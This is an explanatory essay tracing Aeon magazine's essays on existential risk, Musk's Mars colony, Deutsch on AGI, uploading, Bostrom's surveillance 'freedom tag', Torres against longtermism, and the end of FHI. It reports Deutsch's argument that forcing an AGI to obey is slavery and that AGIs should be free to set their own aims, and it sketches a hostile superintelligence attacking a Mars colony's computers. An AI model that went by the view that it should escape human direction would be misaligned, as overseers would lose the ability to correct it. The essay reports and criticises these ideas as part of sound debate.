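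The tabloids were not solely to blame for the misunderstanding. Months before the interview, BioEdge's *Death's too good for these crims, says Oxford bioethicist* had already treated the original post as advocacy. Ari Schulman, in The New Atlantis, called it a "cartoon supervillain proposal" and complained that it raised no ethical objection to any of the methods. He also dismissed the death-row argument that Roache had cited in her defence, because it showed only that longer lives might be too lenient a punishment. He thought Oxford's ethicists habitually imagined terrible uses of biotechnology, argued mostly in favour of them and then claimed to be neutral. He worried that such discussions made people forget they could refuse to pursue such uses at all.

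Roache replied that she was not a transhumanist, and that she had argued in a 2008 paper for assessing technologies before they arrive. Schulman accepted that, but objected to a one-sided discussion presented as disinterested. His description fits the blog post fairly well, although Roache conceded in it that people could dispute whether the methods were humane. It fits the interview less well, because she spent part of the interview questioning her earlier proposals.

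Later in March she published a clarification, *The future of punishment*. She wrote that she endorsed none of the methods, was not a scientist and was not in charge of anyone. She did not think retribution was the only purpose of punishment, but she was open to the idea that it mattered, partly because people might take revenge if the state did not punish criminals. The paper she was writing with Sandberg and Maslen dealt with broader questions, such as whether prison staff could remove a phone implanted under a prisoner's skin, which would require surgery without consent. When a reader objected to the language of the Pelka post, she accepted the criticism and said the post was far more emotional than her usual writing.

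The correction did not spread as widely as the story. In 2018, CathNews NZ's *Biotechnology could let us extend convicts' lives indefinitely* still described "a team of scientists led by Rebecca Roache". In a later interview, The Long and Short's *How radical life extension will transform how we think about punishment*, Roache said that the paper was still unfinished and was really a book. She had been surprised by how many people wrote to tell her that nobody should be punished.

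### "Exodus" and the million people

For "Exodus", Andersen visited the rocket factory of Musk's company, SpaceX, and asked him why anyone should spend money on space while people on Earth were suffering. He had asked Bostrom much the same question two years earlier, and Musk gave a similar answer. Musk said that curing disease and ending poverty would be irrelevant if a catastrophe then wiped out humanity, so there was "a strong humanitarian argument for making life multi-planetary". In io9's *We Have a "Duty" to Explore Space, Says Elon Musk*, the quotation continues with a duty to preserve "the light of consciousness". Bostrom had at least tried to compare the value of reducing extinction risk with that of other good causes, whereas Musk's answer explains why extinction matters but not why Mars would be the best way to prevent it.

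Musk told Andersen that a lasting colony would need about a million people. Genetic diversity alone would require far fewer, judging by the small founding group in the Americas that "Omens" mentioned. The larger number has more to do with industry. In the passage that Longreads excerpted, Musk explained that the colonists would have to mine and refine everything themselves, without trees, oil or breathable air. If the colony still needed computer chips or medicines from Earth, it would die out some time after Earth did.

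He then worked out the transport. At 100 passengers a trip, a million people need 10,000 trips, not counting children born on Mars. Each passenger trip would need about ten cargo trips, adding another 100,000. The total is 110,000, which Musk rounded to 100,000. Earth and Mars line up favourably every 26 months, or about 46 times a century, so finishing within the century Musk had in mind would take roughly 2,400 departures each time. An article in Scientific American gives a lower estimate of about 7,000 passenger trips and more than 50,000 food flights, excluding machinery and materials.

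A million people on Mars sounded like a fantasy to Andersen. He imagined cramped colonists seven months from help, with fragile governments and perhaps civil war or cannibalism, and pointed out that Roanoke and Jamestown had broken down in much gentler surroundings. Yet he counted himself among those who "still buy into cosmic manifest destiny", and he ended the essay by comparing Musk to a preacher who promises a miracle.

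L. M. Sacasas picked out this religious language in *Elon Musk Prophet of Cosmic Manifest Destiny* (The Frailest Thing, 2014). He saw Andersen's essay as an example of the "religion of technology", in which people look to machines for what they once sought from God. He paired Musk's wish to conquer space with the investor Peter Thiel's wish to conquer time by extending life. Much of the religious imagery is Andersen's own, including the "cathedral-like" factory and the comparisons with Noah and Moses, but Musk himself said humanity was on a path to becoming "godlike in its capabilities". Sacasas's reading helps to explain the essay's appeal, but it does not show that the insurance argument is wrong, since a plan described in religious terms can still reduce a risk.

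Musk also told Andersen why the galaxy might seem silent. We might be living in a simulation, aliens might be watching us like mould in a petri dish, or there might be "a whole lot of dead, one-planet civilisations". The last theory is a version of the great filter, and Musk took it as a reason to hurry. But if civilisations keep dying before they spread, some of them presumably had the same idea and died anyway. Sandberg and his colleagues later argued that the silence may not need such an explanation.

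### Would a second planet help?

The Economist later dismissed Musk's fear of extinction as "claptrap", on the grounds that wars and diseases do not kill everyone, and called it ignoble to hide from the Earth's dangers. *The goodness of being multi-planetary*, a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, defended him. It put the natural risk of human extinction at no more than about one in a million a year, which still averages 7,200 deaths annually, and considered man-made risks much larger. It also rejected the charge of cowardice, since nobody blames Japanese villagers who move uphill to escape tsunamis, and early settlers on Mars would face more danger than they left behind.

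How much a colony helps depends on whether the same disaster would hit both planets. Suppose each has a 1 per cent chance of destruction in a century. If the dangers are independent, the chance of losing both is one in 10,000. If a tenth of the disasters would hit both planets, it rises to about one in 1,000.

A self-sufficient Mars colony would survive an asteroid or a supervolcano on Earth, but some people on Earth probably would too. One commenter on the Practical Ethics post argued that even after a nuclear war and a pandemic, the Earth would seem like paradise compared with Mars. Next Big Idea Club's *Um, No, We're Not Colonizing Mars* cites the planet's low gravity, high radiation, lack of air and poisonous soil. Bunkers on Earth could protect against many of the same disasters at a small fraction of the cost.

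Mars has a clearer advantage against an engineered plague, because a journey of several months is a natural quarantine. Distance would also give some protection in a nuclear war, unless the colony had taken sides. It would give less protection against a hostile superintelligence, which could send machines that need neither air nor food, or use radio to attack the computers that keep the colonists alive. According to the Practical Ethics post, such an AI would be unlikely to stop at one world, but distance might at least delay it.

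As a rough illustration, if a Mars colony removed every risk except AI, Toby Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* of existential risk over the next hundred years would fall from one in six to about one in ten. This assumes the colony is self-sufficient from the start of the century, but Musk expected to need most of a century to build one. No settlement in Antarctica can support itself yet, as another commenter noted, even though the air there is breathable.

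Musk's timetable for Mars has moved both earlier and later since "Exodus". An extract from the essay in the Lowy Institute's *Elon Musk's mission to Mars* (2014) puts the departure of the first crewed missions in the mid-2030s and a working colony by 2040. The essay also mentions Musk's work on a rocket that could land and fly again, and SpaceX first landed one after an orbital launch in December 2015. Newswav's *Musk says SpaceX vision for Mars will save humanity* reports that he later predicted an uncrewed landing as soon as 2026 and people on Mars before 2030. Falk (2025), in *Book Review*, reports that he had suggested a million inhabitants by 2050.

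In February 2026 Musk wrote that SpaceX had shifted its focus to building a city on the Moon, which he thought would take less than ten years, compared with more than twenty for Mars. He still intended to start building a city on Mars in about five to seven years, close to the date in "Exodus". According to the earlier Practical Ethics post, a Moon base would be nearly as good a refuge as Mars. But the Moon is only about three days away, so travellers could bring a plague there before any of them felt ill.

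## Aeon's other writers, its later critics and the evidence of influence

Andersen's essays presented the views of FHI's researchers at length, but other Aeon writers disagreed with those researchers about machine minds, uploading and the speed of technological change. Much of the magazine covered other subjects. The recommendation site Longform listed Aeon essays from 2014 on dental care in America and childhood amnesia, and one by Andersen on the history of wine.

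### David Deutsch on creative machines

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, wrote "Creative Blocks", an essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI), for Aeon in 2012, before "Omens" came out. The Oxford Martin School (2012), whose founding gift from James Martin also established FHI, put an abridged version on its website.

Deutsch argued that AGI must be possible because a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can imitate any physical object, including the brain, in as much detail as anyone likes. Some program could therefore do whatever a brain does. Yet he thought researchers had made no progress towards such a program in sixty years, because they lacked an idea from philosophy. He held that people create knowledge by guessing at explanations and criticising their guesses, as Karl Popper had argued about science, and that nobody knew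 how to write a program that did the same. Deutsch compared building a mind out of rewards and punishments to curing infections by balancing the body's humours.

Dewey's oracle learns that way, from presses of a button. Dewey supposed a machine could become brilliant at engineering and never question its one fixed aim. Deutsch thought real creativity includes the ability to criticise any idea, so a program that could never break its makers' rules would lack what makes a thinker a person. He dismissed the worry about a machine that turns the universe into paperclips. Creative people have always been able to do great harm, he wrote, and the remedy is a society in which good ideas keep prevailing over bad ones, whether the thinkers are humans or machines.

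He also concluded that, because an AGI would be a person, depriving it of its computer could be murder and forcing it to obey would be slavery. Enslaving AGIs would also be reckless, he argued, because "creative beings cannot be enslaved forever". He left open whether a thousand identical copies of one program should get a thousand votes. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he again wanted AGIs to be free to form their own conjectures. According to the book's introduction to his essay, several other contributors would consider this dangerous.

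FHI's researchers could accept that an AGI might be a person and still fear it. Deutsch's position requires that creative minds can revise their aims and will usually do so for the better, but many clever people have changed theirs for the worse.

Later progress in AI has counted against Deutsch's view of how to build intelligence. Developers have trained systems largely on examples and rewards, and those systems now help to prove famous theorems. Deutsch could reply that they are still not people, but this seems to conflict with his claim that only people can create new explanations, because a new proof looks a lot like a new explanation.

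Deutsch and FHI's Stuart Armstrong both drew conclusions from the small difference between humans and chimpanzees. Armstrong inferred that a little extra intelligence brings a great deal of extra power. Deutsch, who was thinking of the difference in DNA, inferred that the secret of general intelligence must be compact. He thought a single idea might be enough, while Andersen later guessed it would take ten.

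### Would an upload feel anything?

Michael Hanlon, a British science writer, wrote about the hard problem of consciousness, the question of why brain activity comes with any experience at all. Mind Matters (2021) dates his essay, "The mental block", to 9 October 2013. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Mind's Enduring Mysteries* (2013), Hanlon supposed that a brain scan could reveal that someone was looking at a painting of sunflowers, and that a scream would signal the pain of a hammer blow to the shin. Neither would tell an observer what it was like to see the flowers or feel the pain, or even prove that the person felt anything. One could imagine a creature that walked, joked and ran from danger with no inner life. Hanlon offered no solution, and suspected that the rest of science might be a sideshow by comparison.

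The Princeton neuroscientist Michael Graziano saw less of a mystery. A Boston University blog quoted his Aeon essay from that August, in which he remarked that philosophers often treat other minds as unknowable, although people spend much of their time attributing consciousness to each other. In Graziano's theory, the brain also attributes consciousness to itself by building a simplified description of its own attention. Under this theory, a computer that ran the same description would be as sure of its own awareness as people are of theirs.

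He turned to mind uploading in December. In his opening, which a blogger quoted in *Virtual afterlives will transform humanity* (2013), he suggested that the simulated brain could leave out irrelevant physical detail, much as a phonograph reproduces music without the instruments. Kill Screen, a video game magazine, found the essay creepy and quoted his statement that the change would feel like entering a scanner and coming out somewhere else.

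It would feel like that to the copy, but if the scan left the body alive, the original would also walk out of the scanner, still dying, and would have gained only a successor with the same memories. Graziano himself called the result "a second you". Roache had raised the same difficulty about punishing an upload for a murder, and it also applies to an afterlife.

Hanlon's doubt is more basic. If behaviour cannot prove experience, an upload could talk with its grandchildren for years without anyone knowing whether it felt anything. Graziano's theory explains why the upload would insist that it was conscious, but Hanlon could answer that his imaginary creature would do the same.

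Hanlon disagreed with FHI's outlook more directly in "The Golden Quarter", from December 2014. Bostrom's case for alarm began with accelerating technology, but Hanlon argued that progress had stalled after a burst from about 1945 to 1971. If he was right, humanity is drawing fewer balls from Bostrom's urn. This is only modest comfort, since one bad ball would be enough to cause a catastrophe, and one field can advance quickly while others stall, as AI has done since.

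### Schellenberg and the next billion years

J. L. Schellenberg, a Canadian philosopher of religion, shared FHI's interest in the far future but not its sense of emergency. In *The End is Not Near* (2014), which a reader had reposted in full by 19 February, he asked his audience to picture a 20-foot line representing a billion years, roughly the time until the Sun makes the Earth too hot for life to keep evolving. Philosophy, science and religion began about 50,000 years ago, so their history takes up about a hundredth of an inch. Humanity would need nearly half a million more years to reach an eighth of an inch.

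Schellenberg gave several reasons why people who accept the deep past ignore the deep future. Most human goals succeed or fail within a lifetime. We can learn who we are from fossils, but we can't dig up the fossils of our descendants. He also blamed the Bible, and recalled helping his father put up a sign at the end of their drive that announced the return of Jesus. He thought secular culture had produced its own versions of the approaching end because everyone wants to live in the most consequential period of history.

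That suspicion could apply to Bostrom's and Toby Ord's warnings about the present age. But a flattering belief can still be true, and nuclear weapons are new. Past false alarms also don't prove much, because of the selection effect Bostrom had discussed with Andersen.

Schellenberg wanted people to conclude that inquiry may have barely begun, and to be more patient with strange ideas. He defended Thomas Nagel, a philosopher who had been harshly criticized for suggesting that nature might have purposes, but thought Nagel was as short-sighted as his critics in calling the standard view almost certainly false. Schellenberg never claimed that humanity would survive for the rest of the timeline. By the doomsday argument, our being so close to its start would even be a reason to expect a shorter one.

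### Bostrom's freedom tag

In February 2021, more than five years after Andersen left, Bostrom wrote for Aeon himself. In *How vulnerable is the world?*, he and his FHI colleague Matthew van der Merwe returned to the urn and asked what would follow if it contained a black ball. Their "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that at some level of technology civilisation will almost certainly destroy itself unless states adopt policing or global government far beyond anything in history. They considered it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

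The danger could take several forms. Individuals might be able to destroy cities, as they could if anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home. A new weapon might let a state destroy all its enemy's forces at once, so that each side would attack for fear of the other attacking first. Or millions of people might each do a small amount of harm that adds up to a disaster, as drivers would if today's emissions caused 20 degrees of warming.

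In the kitchen-sink case, the police would have to be almost perfect. If 10,000 people tried to build a bomb and the police stopped 99.9 per cent of them, ten would still succeed. Bostrom and van der Merwe therefore sketched a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone would wear around the neck. Software would watch the recordings and alert officers, who could speak to the wearer or send a drone. Bostrom and van der Merwe chose the Orwellian name on purpose. They warned that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, and they declined to say whether its benefits outweighed its dangers.

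But they argued against simply waiting, because a surveillance network takes years to build and a blogger might explain a deadly new technique within days of its discovery. A government could build the network early and leave most of it switched off, but it would then have what they called "turnkey totalitarianism". A permanent tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe, so the network might lead to a disaster as bad as the one it was meant to prevent. Whether to build it depends on how likely each disaster is, and they estimated neither probability. Their more modest proposals, which don't depend on those probabilities, were to give the Biological Weapons Convention inspection powers and to limit DNA synthesis to a small number of closely monitored providers.

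### Torres against longtermism

That October, Aeon published an attack on longtermism by Émile Torres, a philosopher who had once accepted it. Torres had made a similar case in July in *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (2021), published in Current Affairs. The July article opens with a remark by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, that climate change would not be an existential risk unless there were a runaway scenario.

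Torres argued in Aeon that longtermists treat humanity like a person with a potential to fulfil, and rank nothing above fulfilling it. In Torres's view, this makes a disaster that leaves enough survivors a temporary setback, and means that the people climate change will kill, many of them in poor countries, hardly count. Torres also blamed much of the environmental crisis on the ambition to master nature through technology, and argued that longtermists might therefore be encouraging what threatens us.

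The other main charge was fanaticism. Torres quoted a calculation in which Bostrom allowed a 1 per cent chance that the future could hold 10⁵⁴ people. The expected number of future lives is then 10⁵², and reducing the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰ would save an average of 10³² lives, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. A political leader who accepted this calculation could use it to excuse almost any atrocity that seemed to make the future slightly safer.

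Longtermists replied that Torres had cut quotations short. Bostrom wrote that reducing existential risk should be the top priority for standard utilitarians, but he is not one. He called a recoverable collapse of civilisation "a small misstep for mankind", but his next sentence suggested that people should perhaps regard both collapse and extinction as unimaginably bad. Longtermists also argued that whether climate change could cause human extinction is a question for scientists, and that someone who thinks it couldn't may still work hard to stop it. They said humanity's "potential" refers to billions of people who would otherwise never live.

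These replies weaken the charge of callousness more than the charge of fanaticism. Some defenders said that nobody should use Bostrom's sum to guide policy. But if it shouldn't influence what anyone does, it can't be much of a reason to spend money on existential risk instead of malaria. A better defence is that longtermism doesn't depend on the sum. Much of Torres's essay criticises Bostrom's hopes for space settlement and digital minds, but William MacAskill, the philosopher who proposed the term "longtermism" in 2017, meant something broader than those hopes. Ord's appeal to the interests of people alive today doesn't depend on the sum either.

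### Banks, Morrison and the end of FHI

Jennifer Banks came to transhumanism while researching a book about birth. Her Aeon essay, *What awaits us?*, contrasted Bostrom with the novelist Toni Morrison. In a 1996 lecture, Morrison complained that people could no longer imagine a human future beyond about 2030. She asked her audience to think about the years 4000 and 20000, as a longtermist might, but expected humans to reach them as they always had, through birth and death. A reader had responded to the essay by 9 February 2024, in the blog post *Defending Humanism* (2024).

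Banks found a different concern in Bostrom's 2004 paper "The Future of Human Evolution". Bostrom feared that competition would favour efficient machines with no consciousness and squeeze out creatures that spend time on jokes, poetry and parties. These machines resemble Hanlon's creature without an inner life, except that they would fill the world. Banks gave Bostrom credit for wanting to protect the jokers and poets, but his solution was a single global authority able to see into everyone's life, down to their genes. She connected this authority with the freedom tag and described the result as a surveillance order built on "a paranoid fear of human action".

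She was right that the idea runs through Bostrom's work, although he and van der Merwe had hedged it more than her summary suggests. She was writing about which future we would willingly choose, and Morrison's is clearly the better choice. But Bostrom was arguing about what people might have to accept if a black ball turned up, and Banks did not say how a free society would survive one.

She described Bostrom as the director of the Future of Humanity Institute, which closed within months. Ough recounts that on 16 April 2024 the institute's website was replaced by a short statement attributing the closure to "increasing administrative headwinds" from Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy.

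### What readers did with the essays

Readers shared essays by Aeon's other writers as well as Andersen's. io9's *Will philosophy unlock the puzzle that is artificial intelligence?* called Deutsch's essay a must-read, and io9's *Humans, why can't you think more than 5 minutes beyond the present?* quoted Schellenberg at length. The newsletter NextDraft's *Life Among the Machines* was still recommending Deutsch's essay in January 2015. One of the few figures comes from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, where *David Deutsch On Artificial Intelligence*, a thread started by a user called thewarrior in December 2013, collected 100 points and 59 comments. One commenter accused Deutsch of the arrogance typical of theoretical physicists.

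Links and votes measure attention, but people who say that an Aeon essay changed what they believed or did are much harder to find. The clearest case concerns Deutsch's essay. According to the notes for the podcast episode *Deutsch's "Creative Blocks"*, one of the hosts went back to university and took a master's degree in AI because of it. That essay, however, rejected the way FHI's researchers thought about AI.

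Nobody seems to have measured how many people first met existential risk in Aeon. Surveys have asked members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, where they first heard of the movement, but these leave out readers of "Omens" who never joined. Torres wrote in 2021 that few people outside elite universities and Silicon Valley had heard of longtermism. That was an impression, and Torres was arguing that longtermism had too much power, but the remark hardly suggests that Aeon had made the idea familiar to the public.

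### Other ways to meet the same ideas

The arguments in "Omens" were already available elsewhere. In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who had known Bostrom among the Extropians, started LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning whose members constantly discussed dangerous AI. In November 2012 newspapers in several countries reported that the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Tallinn were setting up a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge. "Omens" came out three months later and gave general readers a long, careful account of FHI's work well before The New Yorker did in its November 2015 profile of Bostrom.

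Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in July 2014. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter in August, adding that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and in October he compared building AI to summoning a demon. According to Ough, Bill Gates and Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, also praised the book, and Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee in October 2015. Some of FHI's influence did not depend on publicity. Jan Leike and Paul Christiano both spent time there before they helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to steer its training.

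From the summer of 2014, an interested reader might have picked up these ideas from Musk, *Superintelligence* or a magazine, and probably could not say which came first. Any separate effect of Aeon should be easiest to see in the sixteen months or so between "Omens" and *Superintelligence*, but the evidence from that period consists mostly of links and comments. The magazine had no visible influence on Musk's warnings, since he had praised Bostrom's book weeks before "Exodus" came out. Effective altruists have since recommended Aeon's account of Bostrom alongside The New Yorker's, so "Omens" kept some readers among people already interested.

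### Andersen at The Atlantic

Andersen kept returning to these subjects after he left Aeon. His 2020 article describes how Xi Jinping's government was using AI to tighten its control over China, and exporting the technology. Seven months later, Bostrom and van der Merwe presented their freedom tag as a thought experiment. In 2023 Andersen asked what would happen when AI models had been trained on everything people have written, and profiled Altman, by then the head of OpenAI. His 2025 article "The Nuclear Club Might Soon Double" was about the spread of nuclear weapons, which "Omens" had ranked low as a threat to the whole species. On 30 September 2025 the Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank, released an 86-minute episode of its podcast, Futurology, in which Andersen and the producer Grant Slater discussed deep time. They started with the bristlecone pines and went on to Musk, longtermism,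 alien life, the limits of AI and whether machines or animals are conscious.
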